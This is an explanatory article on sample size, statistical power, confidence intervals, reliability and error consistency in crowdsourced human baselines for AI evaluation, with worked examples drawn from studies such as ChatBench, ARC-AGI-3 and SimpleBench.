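# Sample size and replicability in crowdsourced human studies used to evaluate AI

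## What a human baseline is and where its errors come from

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform or respond on a task, which researchers compare with an AI model's results. Claims that a model is "superhuman" at reading charts, or that it fills in surveys the way people do, depend on such a baseline. The data usually come from crowdsourced studies. Researchers post a task on an online panel such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose members take studies for pay.

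Readers often cannot tell how reliable a human baseline is. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only the remaining 21 gave both. Kang and colleagues point out that some of the undocumented studies may have been careful, but readers cannot check.

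### How a crowdsourced study runs

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is a good example because it describes its procedure in unusual detail. It compared how well people answer exam questions alone and with a chatbot's help. The answers people gave alone are a human baseline in the ordinary sense.

The researchers recruited 650 workers on Prolific who lived in the US, spoke fluent English and had not taken part in a pilot. Each worker earned $5 for about 25 minutes, plus 10 cents per correct answer to encourage effort. Because the bonus could also encourage workers to look up answers, the researchers had them promise repeatedly not to use outside tools and disabled copy-and-paste for the question text. They also compared a pilot that paid bonuses with one that did not. Accuracy was only 3 points higher with the bonus, too little to suggest much cheating.

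Every participant was also given an attention check, a question that catches people who are not reading, and 99.5% passed. Chang and colleagues preregistered their rules for excluding data. They dropped people who did not finish or who failed the check, and if someone reloaded the page and received new questions, they kept only the first attempt. They then averaged the remaining data.

Other studies also recruited on Prolific, but they admitted different groups of people and set different rules. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew 424 people from a Prolific pool with experience in evaluating AI models, paid them £15 an hour, and excluded four who failed attention checks. It let participants use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) admitted only people with a bachelor's degree and an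 approval rate of at least 98% on earlier work, and paid them £3 for 20 minutes.

### Two kinds of claim

One kind of claim is that a model scores higher or lower than people. For example, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which players score higher by using fewer actions.

The meaning of a comparison with a human baseline depends on which human the baseline describes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public whom the foundation tested in person. The foundation at first used the second-best player on each level as its baseline, then switched to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could decide the record. It also calls the games 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that at least two people solved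 each game, but only 145 of the 342 recorded plays of the 25 public games ended in a solve. The original ARC puzzles show the same gap between what at least someone can solve and how often people succeed. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts from over 1,700 people. An earlier version (2024) put average accuracy at 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 790 of all 800 puzzles could be solved by at least one person within three attempts.

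The other kind of claim is that a model behaves as people do in its answers, errors or variation. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, tests such claims with 20 datasets, ranging from moral decisions to economic choices. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined whether a language model can stand in for individual people. For each of 1,567 participants, the researchers correlated the person's actual answers with the model's predictions, and then with the plain average of everyone else's answers. The mean correlation was 0.350 for the model and 0.415 for the average, where 1 would be perfect tracking. The model therefore did worse than a method that used no information about the person.

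A model can score higher than people without getting the same items right and wrong as they do. In Kang and colleagues' study, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5%, while people scored at most 81.0%. But even the models whose right and wrong answers best matched people's reached an agreement of only about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between one participant and the majority of the others was 0.63.

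### Four sources of error

Some baselines disagree because the studies measured different things, not because of error. Kang and colleagues showed people the same images either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question before or after the image. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0% across these conditions. Thirteen of 20 models beat the people who had only 80 milliseconds, while six beat those who knew the question beforehand and had unlimited time. A larger sample would not settle which comparison is right, so researchers can only state which condition their baseline describes.

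Within a fixed procedure, errors come from four sources: which people and which items the researchers sampled, noise in each response, and responses that are not honest human work.

A human baseline can be wrong because of chance in who was sampled. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) put 40 questions about industrial maintenance to nine people, who scored between 25% and 67.5% and averaged 45%. A different nine people would probably have had a different average. A baseline can also be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative. *PICon* (2026) recruited 63 people by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in further participants, and the group skewed towards Korean nationals. The researchers stopped recruiting once the baseline figures had settled. This helps guard against chance error but doesn't correct the skew, because the average of an unrepresentative group also settles as the group grows.

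Whom to sample depends partly on the research question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, does not specify whom to sample, but it requires developers to report the number of people, their qualifications, and any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample.

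The items each person judges are also a sample. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The top scorer was a human, but several models beat the other 72 people. Every model judged the whole dataset, while each person judged only part of it. When the researchers rescored the models on only the items the top scorer had seen, the models as a group did worse than on the full dataset. Comparing raw scores would have hidden that these items were harder for the models.

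Individual responses are noisy because people slip, guess or change their minds. In the easiest condition of Kang and colleagues' study, which had four to nine online participants per item, participants agreed unanimously on only 44.8% of items. When three out of five people choose the same answer, it is hard to tell whether people really disagree about the item or two of them misread it. This noise also sets a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how closely even a perfect model could match the data. Models are noisy too, so Chang and colleagues asked each model each question 50 times.

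Some participants click through without reading, paste the question into a chatbot, or have a program take the study for them. A larger sample does not cancel out these errors. Random clicking lowers the baseline towards chance, while chatbot help usually raises it towards the model's score, so the study partly compares the model with itself. Researchers disagree on how strictly to exclude such participants. Kang and colleagues kept online participants who failed up to two of eight attention checks, although 84 of the 100 passed all eight.

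### Putting a number on the error

Suppose nine people take a test and average 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. A different nine people would get a different average, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, or 15 / √9 = 5 points here.

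A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In large samples it extends about two standard errors either side of the average. With nine people the multiplier is 2.31, because nine scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. The standard error here is 5 points, so the interval extends 2.31 × 5, or about 11.5 points, either side of the average, from 68.5% to 91.5%. With a hundred people and the same average and spread, it would extend about 3 points either side.

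| People | Standard error (points) | 95% interval, either side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A model's score of 88% is clearly above the average person's if the baseline comes from a hundred people, but a baseline of nine people is too small to tell.

The example is realistic. In *DiagnosticIQ*, nine people's scores spanned 42.5 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 14 points and a confidence interval of roughly 34% to 56% around the human average of 45%. The paper tested its 29 models against 45% as if that figure were exact, which understates the uncertainty.

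The human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, comes from nine people, who averaged 83.7%. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page calls the figure provisional and notes that the nine answered only some of the 213 questions. The benchmark's makers once cited the figure as a human win over Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. By September 2026 a newer version, Claude Fable 5.1, had scored 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary that also gives the number of questions per person as 25. Even if all nine people were equally able, chance over 25 questions each would leave an interval of nearly 6 points on either side of their average. Both the human lead and the model's later lead are smaller than that, so the baseline can't confirm either.

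Effect size (d) is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On the imaginary test, a gap of 3 points is a d of 0.2. Collecting more data makes an effect easier to detect but does not make it larger. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the gap between the model and the crowd's average was about 0.29, calculated using the spread of the per-person differences instead of individual scores. With 1,567 people, that gap was more than eleven standard errors from zero. With nine people, it would have been less than one standard error from zero, too little to distinguish it from chance.

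Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers can calculate it before they recruit anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* planned for 50 people in each of four groups. Its researchers had to guess how much scores would vary, and they assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which is the value for scores spread evenly between 35% and 95%. Under that assumption, the study had an 89% chance of showing that one group was no more than 10 points worse than another if the two were actually about equal.

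Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than from noise. If the imaginary test has 25 questions, luck alone would give the scores of equally able people a standard deviation of about 8 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation of all scores is 15 points, noise accounts for about 8²/15², or 28%, of the variance, and the reliability is roughly 0.7. A longer test would be more reliable.

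A confidence interval like those in the table covers only part of the error. If a hundred people all answer the same 40 questions, the 3 points reflect how much the result might change with different people, but not how much it might change with different questions. The interval also doesn't account for the error introduced if some of the hundred are chatbots.

### Where to spend a fixed budget

In Kang and colleagues' online study, 100 participants answered 240 items each, giving 24,000 responses. The researchers spread these over 960 items and four viewing conditions, so a typical item received six responses in each condition. With the same number of responses, they could have collected 25 judgments per condition on a quarter of the items. They could also have recruited 1,000 people to answer 24 items each, though each additional participant needs instructions and practice before giving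 any useful data.

Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise more participants, more trials per participant, or more judgments per item. Those who favour more participants argue that a claim about people in general needs enough people to support it, and that asking the same nine people more questions doesn't enlarge the sample. Those who favour more trials argue that a handful of answers measures any individual poorly, and that an effect hidden by noise across a large group can be clear within a few well-measured individuals. Others want more judgments per item, particularly for claims about behaviour, because researchers need to know how people respond to each item to tell whether a model errs where people do.

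Regardless of how they divide the budget, researchers also disagree about whether crowdsourced results replicate with new participants and whether the respondents are attentive humans. They disagree about how high a perfect model could score against such noisy data, and about what evidence shows that a model matches people, since a small enough study will fail to detect almost any difference.

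## The case for more participants

Researchers who favor spending the budget on more participants point out that a claim such as "People score 80% on this test" is about a population, and asking the same few people more questions does little to make the estimate more precise. In the earlier example, the average score of nine people had a standard error of 5 points, mostly because of real differences between them. Even with unlimited questions, it would have fallen only to about 4.2. Giving the original 25 questions to 100 people would reduce it to 1.5.

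There is a second complaint about small samples. They often miss real effects, and the effects they do find come out too large.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot's help raises people's scores by assigning n people to work with the chatbot and n to work without it. If individual scores have standard deviation σ, each group's average has a standard error of σ/√n. The variances of the two averages add, so the difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2/n), or √(2/n) in units of d.

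The usual test counts a difference as statistically significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that size, about half of all studies would fall short by chance, so power would be 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This gives

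d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and therefore n ≈ 15.7/d²,

which people usually remember as 16 divided by d squared. An effect of d = 0.5 needs 63 people per group and an effect of d = 0.2 needs 393. On the earlier imaginary test, those are differences of 7.5 and 3 points. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

Comparing people with a model's score takes fewer participants than comparing two groups of people, if the researchers treat the score as exact. Only the people's average then varies, so the study needs 32 people for d = 0.5 and 197 for d = 0.2, half the number needed in each group of a two-group comparison.

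Studies with yes-or-no outcomes also need large samples to detect small differences. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared how flattering chatbots are when people reach them in different ways. Its planning calculation showed that distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57% required 796 observations per condition. Those observations were chatbot responses, but a study of people would need as many independent answers.

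The weak point of a power calculation is d, which researchers have to choose before they have any data. Many use a conventional value. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested ways to stop people misreading explanations of AI decisions, assumed a "medium" effect (d = 0.5 in the two-group case) and calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions. If the true difference between two of those conditions were d = 0.2, a comparison with 53 people in each would detect it only about 18% of the time. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which compared people with language models at reasoning about other minds, assumed a "large" difference between groups, which reduced the requirement to 13 per group. The study tested 172 people, so the low requirement did no harm, but it mostly reflects the researchers' optimism about the size of the effect.

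### Why small studies exaggerate

For example, the true difference on the same test might be 3 points. Researchers run the study many times and report only the significant results.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant difference (points) | Average significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 29% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 393 | 80% | 2.1 | 3.4 |

With 25 people per group, a true difference of 3 points is not significant even if the study measures it exactly. The measured difference has to be at least 8.3 points in either direction, so significant results are on average more than three times the size of the true difference, and about one in thirty has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call these magnitude errors and sign errors, and recommend that researchers estimate both when they design a study. They say the hardest part is, again, finding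 a plausible effect size from outside evidence.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give an example in which 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A sample of 25 people shows a significant preference only about 30% of the time. Significance requires at least 18 of the 25 (72%) to choose B, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true preference. With 100 people, 61 votes for B are enough, and the result is significant more than 80% of the time.

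Researchers have seen the same thing in real data by drawing small samples from large ones. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* studied how well the location of brain damage predicts lost abilities. About 37% of the samples of 30 patients gave a significant result, and in those the damage explained 26% of the variation between patients on average, compared with about 12% in large samples. The problem is worse for weaker effects. In *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, samples of 30 people had about 10% power, and 98.6% of the significant differences in brain activity were more than five times as large as in the full dataset. Both studies concern patients rather than online panels, but the mechanism is statistical and does not depend on who takes part.

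*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that a significant result is no more impressive for coming from a small study, because noise can carry an estimate over the significance threshold as easily as a real effect can. Significant estimates from small studies tend to be exaggerated, which is one reason why replications tend to find smaller effects. This exaggeration comes from selecting results for significance. A small study that reports its estimate whatever it turns out to be is imprecise but not biased upwards. Preregistration and publishing null results would therefore remove much of the exaggeration without adding participants, but small studies would still miss real effects.

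### Planning for a narrow interval

Researchers who collect a human baseline usually want to estimate its value. For that purpose, the width of the confidence interval is a better target than statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect a difference from zero.

Detecting a difference and estimating its size can require quite different sample sizes. With 393 people per group and a true difference of 3 points, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the estimate. That interval typically excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the difference is 1 point or 5. Researchers would need about 1,730 people per group to narrow it to 1 point either side.

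For a proportion the calculation is short. Suppose researchers want to know what share of adults can solve a puzzle, and each person tries it once. If the true share is p, the interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) either side. Setting this equal to the margin w and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w².

In the worst case, where half of people can solve the puzzle (p = 0.5), a margin of 10 points requires 97 people, 5 points requires 385, and 3 points requires 1,068. If 80% can solve it, 246 people are enough for a margin of 5 points. Unlike a power calculation, this calculation doesn't require guessing an effect size, and assuming p = 0.5 is always safe.

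Some studies plan for both precision and power. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had 50 people in each group, enough for intervals of about 5 points around each group's accuracy and 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points. The power figure assumes a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would have needed a difference of nearly 10 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also plans for precision, to work out how many human ratings researchers still need when language models rate the same material.

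Precision also suits human baselines because researchers keep using them to evaluate newer models. A study powered to distinguish people from a model that trails them by 20 points will be far too small when the next model trails by 3.

### When a correlation settles

Some comparisons with people use a correlation instead of a difference, and researchers often quote a minimum sample of 250 people for these comparisons. The figure comes from *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013). The paper gives the example of a correlation of 0.40 in a sample of 25 people, which is statistically significant but has a 90% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.65. Replicating it with 80% power would take 1,599 people if the true correlation were 0.07 and 16 if it were 0.65.

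To find out when such estimates stabilize, they simulated a population of a million cases with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases from it. In each sample, they computed the correlation for the first 20 cases, recomputed it after every additional case, and recorded the last point at which it was more than 0.10 from the true value. For a true correlation of 0.2, 80% of the samples stayed within 0.10 of the true value from 238 cases onward. They focused on 0.2 because the average published effect in personality and social psychology is a correlation of about 0.21.

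The figure of 250 participants applies to a small correlation, a tolerance of 0.10 and 80% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% increases the number to 446, while tightening the tolerance to 0.05 instead increases it to more than 1,000. A true correlation of 0.7 stabilizes by 65 participants. Even with 238 participants, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.21 extends about 0.12 on either side.

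The paper said it defined the tolerance on a transformed scale (Fisher's z) that makes correlations of different sizes comparable, but a misplaced parenthesis in the original code left it in plain correlation units. Schönbrodt's corrected code, *corEvol*, reproduces the published numbers when the tolerance is in plain units. On the transformed scale, the required sample size is about 260 whatever the true correlation. The correction to the paper argues that plain units are the better choice, so the rule of thumb doesn't change.

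The 250-case rule is easy to misapply. In personality research, the cases being correlated are people. When researchers correlate a model's score on each item with the average human score on that item, the cases are items, so 250 participants answering 40 items still give a correlation over 40 cases.

### What human rating studies have done

Card and colleagues also checked how large studies in natural language processing were. In 2020 they gathered 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, in which people rated the output of a new system and a baseline on a scale. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. More than a quarter did not state the total number of raters.

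They then estimated power by simulation. They used several large rating datasets to set realistic values for the variation among raters, the variation among items and the remaining noise. They generated artificial studies with a known difference between the systems and counted how often a significance test found it. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with the lowest variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more raters per item. They advised recruiting more raters and running the power analysis first.

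Few studies followed this advice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) repeated the warning and added that most papers analyse rating scales as if the steps between ratings were equal, which lowers power further. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported any statistical measure such as a confidence interval. The median number of items was 170, but the median number of annotators was still three. The two surveys cover different kinds of rating study, so comparing them can't establish a clear trend, but they show no obvious increase in the number of annotators.

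Three raters can be reasonable when they are experts applying a rule, but three people are a poor basis for saying what people prefer. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' survey that described their annotators, 13% used their own authors as annotators.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many judgments a study needs when people see two models' answers and pick the better one, a design that is now common. If a share of 0.5 + δ prefers one model, the study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments for 90% power, so a 56% preference requires about 731. Lee also examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models. In six pairs, the preference was within 10 points of an even split, and a typical one of these would have needed about 500 votes. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means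 the study was too small, and does not show that the models are equal.

The formula treats every judgment as independent. Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt, but votes by the same person tend to be correlated, so 731 judgments from ten people provide less information than 731 judgments from 731 people. Lee also suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. A pilot of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a result of 56% is compatible with anything from a clear preference for one model to a modest preference for the other. A pilot of that size may be adequate as a rough screen, but it cannot determine the final sample size. It is safer to follow Card and colleagues and compute the required sample size for a range of plausible effects.

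### Stopping when the numbers look stable

*PICon* gave human participants the same 50-question interview as chatbots playing a persona and scored how consistent everyone's answers were. The participants arrived in five waves, so the pool grew from 20 to 30, 41, 53 and 63. After each later wave, the researchers compared the whole pool's average scores with those of the previous pool, using a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. None of the twelve comparisons was significant, with p-values between 0.54 and 0.99, and the researchers took this as support for ending recruitment at 63 people.

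The test had almost no chance of finding a significant difference. The final pool of 63 includes the 53 people it is compared with, so the two averages can differ by only 10/63, or 16%, of the gap between the ten newcomers and the original 53. The t-test assumes two separate groups, so it allows for much more chance variation than these overlapping groups would produce. To produce a significant result, the ten newcomers would have had to average about 2.3 standard deviations away from the others, whereas a direct comparison of the ten with the 53 would have detected a gap of 0.7 standard deviations. Any running average changes less as the pool grows, because each new participant has less effect on it.

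Using separate groups would not have fixed the rule. A non-significant difference may mean that two averages are close or that the study is too small to show whether they are, which is more often the case in smaller studies. A rule that stops at the first non-significant difference is therefore easiest to satisfy when researchers have recruited very few people. Showing that two averages are close requires an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

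Researchers could more simply set a precision target, deciding beforehand how wide an interval they can accept and recruiting until they reach it. In *PICon*, the three scores run from 0 to 1 and had final standard deviations of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08, so the intervals extended between 0.01 and 0.02 either side. Even the most variable score needed only about 62 people for a margin of 0.02, though it would have needed 246 for a margin of 0.01. The human baseline was probably precise enough, although the tests don't show this.

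Recruiting more people would not have made the comparison with chatbots much more precise either, because each group of chatbots had only ten personas. If personas vary as much as people do, even an unlimited number of human participants would have cut the standard error of the difference by just 7%.

Another advantage of stopping when the interval is narrow enough is that the decision depends on how much people vary, not on which condition is ahead. Researchers who keep recruiting until a difference becomes significant will find false differences too often. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to justify their sample size, report the smallest effect they could have detected, and explain how they handled this kind of optional stopping.

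### Which people

A large sample can still represent the wrong population. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample so that it captures the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with upper secondary education because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

They would then place each AI system by the percentage of the sample it outperforms. The formula above applies because that percentage is a proportion. A system that beats half of a hundred people could be anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th percentile of the population. The proposal's highest mark is the 99th percentile, which depends on a single person in a sample of a hundred. Burnell and colleagues ask for a "large sample" without giving a number, but placing a system near the top of the human range would take thousands of people.

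*Would I regret being different?* (2025), a study of attitudes to using AI at work, recruited a convenience sample on Prolific. It admitted only UK residents who spoke fluent English, had finished at least ten earlier studies and had an approval rate above 99%. Even so, 59 people, nearly a fifth, failed the attention check. The 245 who remained are practised, compliant survey takers who would probably do better than the average adult on a test of careful reading. *Explanation Navigator* set a looser approval threshold of 95%. Half of its participants were women, but 46% were between 30 and 44 years old.

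University samples can be even narrower. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recruited 30 people, with an average age of 26, through mailing lists and personal availability. According to its power analysis, 30 was enough because every participant saw all six conditions. That may be enough to detect an effect among similar people, but a power analysis doesn't test whether other people would respond the same way.

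How much an unusual sample matters depends on the claim. When researchers randomly assign people to two conditions, even an unusual sample gives a fair comparison, and the result carries over to other people if the effect is similar for them. A human baseline depends more on who takes part, because it measures how well people perform, and performance varies with age, education and experience with tests. Quotas can match a panel to the population on measured characteristics such as age and sex, but not on willingness to take online studies for pay.

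### What more people cannot repair

Some errors do not shrink as more people take part. V*, one of the benchmarks that Kang and colleagues reran, has questions about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but their participants reached only 60.6% in the easiest condition, using a different answer format and a sample of the items. On one item, 13 of the 14 models that read image and question together answered correctly, while no more than two of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details are too small to see on a fixed-size screen, a problem that adding participants would not fix.

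Unreliable tests make effects look smaller. Noise in individual scores widens their spread, so the observed d equals the true d multiplied by the square root of the reliability. On a test with a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 0.5 appears as 0.42, and researchers need 90 people per group instead of 63 to detect it. Adding people restores the lost power, but the estimate still converges on 0.42. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* treats this shrinkage as a separate bias from the exaggeration of effects in small samples, because larger samples reduce the exaggeration, while the shrinkage needs a correction or a more reliable test.

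Dishonest answers are worse because they can't be detected from the averages. Suppose honest participants would average 80% on a test with four options per question, but one participant in ten clicks at random and scores about 25%. The average falls to 74.5%. With 400 people, the 95% interval is only about 2 points either side of 74.5%, so it excludes the true 80%, whereas the wider interval from a sample of nine would probably have included it.

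## The case for more trials from each participant

Adding participants does not make each person's score less noisy. Researchers who study perception reduce that noise by testing a few people for hundreds or thousands of trials each. Smith and Little (2018) defend this tradition in *Small is beautiful*. Hermann Ebbinghaus found his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner ran most of the trials behind his law of sensation on himself. Both laws have held up for more than a century, though Smith and Little admit that famous successes are weak evidence about the typical small study. They add that vision science papers often report only two or three participants, many of them members of the laboratory, and that the field shows no sign of a replication crisis. They offer no count of replications to support this view of the field.

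Smith and Little give much of the credit to good measurement. A vision experiment often looks for a threshold, such as the faintest contrast at which an observer detects a pattern 75% of the time. Contrast is a physical quantity, and enough trials will measure one person's threshold precisely. Because thresholds tend to vary little between observers, three observers may be enough. People differ more on exam-style tasks, as the wide spread of scores in *DiagnosticIQ* showed.

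### Each observer as a replication

If three observers each show an effect in their own data, the study already contains an experiment and two replications. Researchers can then ask how many people show the effect, instead of how large it is on average. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) simulated 50 people whose true effects differed but averaged zero, with 500 noisy trials each. A test on the group average correctly found no average effect, but 32 of the 50 people showed a significant effect individually, when chance would produce two or three. They don't claim that effects often balance this evenly, but a study that tested only the average would miss them when they do.

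Testing a small group in this way can support a limited claim about the population. According to Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, if four out of five observers show an effect, it probably exists in at least a quarter of the population. The same lower limit follows from 6 out of 10, or 22 out of 50. If nobody had the effect, four or more significant results out of five would occur about three times in 100,000. Such a result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but five observers are too few to show whether the effect occurs in a third of people or in nearly everyone.

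### What extra trials do for an average

A human baseline is usually an average, and its error has two parts. Suppose N people complete k trials each. People's true accuracies have a standard deviation of σ_b, and a single trial has a standard deviation of σ_w around the person's own accuracy. Then

variance of the average = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × k).

More people shrink both terms, while more trials per person shrink only the second.

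For example, a budget might cover 2,000 trials on a test where people average 75% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of about 0.75 × 0.25, or a standard deviation of 43 points. The variance that individual answers add to the estimated average depends only on the total number of trials, so it is the same however the researchers divide them. The variance from differences between people is ten times larger with 10 people than with 100.

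| People | Trials each | Standard error of the average (points) | Reliability of one person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 5.1 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the goal is an average, the trials should go to more people.

The last column shows the advantage of many trials, which matters for claims about individuals. Suppose a model scores 90% on this test. If people's true accuracies are normally distributed, the model is better than about 93% of people. But noise spreads 20-trial scores more widely than true accuracies, so the model would beat only about 86% of people's 20-trial scores. With 200 trials each, it would beat about 92%. A study that places a model at a percentile of human performance, as Burnell and colleagues propose, therefore needs both many people and enough trials from each.

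### Power contours

In *Power contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2021) plot the number of people on the horizontal axis and the number of trials per person on the vertical axis, with contours joining designs that have the same statistical power. If single trials had no noise, the 80% power contour would be vertical, because a second trial would add nothing. With noisy trials the contour curves, so a study can reach the same power with fewer people if each completes more trials.

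In one of Baker and colleagues' simulations, the average effect is 1, and the standard deviation is 2 for people's true effects and 10 for single trials. By the formula above and the power calculation in the previous section, 80% power takes about 71 people with 20 trials each, 48 with 50 trials, and 36 with 200. However many trials each person does, the study needs at least 32 people. Baker and colleagues suggest that extra trials stop helping at around 50, but in this example going from 50 to 200 would still reduce the number of participants by a quarter.

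More generally, the ratio σ_w²/σ_b² is the number of trials at which noise adds as much variance to a person's score as real differences between people do. With four times that many trials, the standard error is only 12% above its value with unlimited trials. In the 75% example the ratio is about 19, so trials beyond about 75 per person add little precision to the average.

Baker and colleagues then drew random subsets of people and trials from eight real datasets and calculated the power of each combination. In one dataset, 504 people each chose 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid better. Increasing the choices per person from 5 to 40 halved the number of people needed, from 400 to 200, but increasing them from 40 to 100 barely reduced it further. The ratio here is about 10, so four times the ratio is also 40.

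Another dataset measured how much fainter a pattern people can detect with two eyes than with one. Using all the trials, an average of 225 per person in the two-eye condition, six people were enough for 80% power. Using all 38 people, about 34 trials per condition were enough for the same power. This effect is very large, and each person was compared with themselves, so stable differences in eyesight cancelled out. A baseline average has no such comparison, so differences between people add to its error.

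In all eight datasets, single-trial noise was larger than the variation between participants. Baker and colleagues warn against using these values to plan other studies, and six of the eight datasets used simple patterns such as checkerboards. Studies that show a different image or question on each trial also have variation between items, and this variation limits power even with unlimited participants.

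Baker and colleagues' online calculator also accounts for the overhead of recruiting each person, measured in trials. If instructions and practice take as long as 30 trials, about 24 trials per person gives the most precise average for a given total time (the square root of 30 times the ratio of 19). Running 200 trials per person would be the best choice only if instructions and practice took as long as about 2,000 trials.

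### Error consistency

The argument for more trials is much stronger when the claim is that a model errs where people do. The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. Two respondents, such as a person and a model, answer the same items, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items that both got right or both got wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the respondents have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

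c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For instance, a person and a model might each get 300 of 400 images right. By chance they would agree on 62.5% of the images. If they actually agree on 320, or 80%, then κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47. As in Kang and colleagues' study, a κ of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

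Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. If a model copies the person's result, right or wrong, with probability c, and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, the two agree on every copied item and on a share c_exp of the rest. This makes c_obs = c + (1 − c) × c_exp, and putting that into the formula for κ gives κ = c. A model that copied the person's result on 47% of the items would therefore get a κ of 0.47. Real models don't copy, but the comparison shows how strong the agreement is.

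This reading holds only if the two are equally accurate. When accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1, because the more accurate respondent makes too few errors to match the other's. If a person scores 75% and a model 95%, they must disagree on at least 20% of the items, and κ can't exceed 0.27 however human-like the model's errors are. A model that makes no errors always gets a κ of 0, because observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy. κ can therefore fall as models improve, even if they process images in a more human way.

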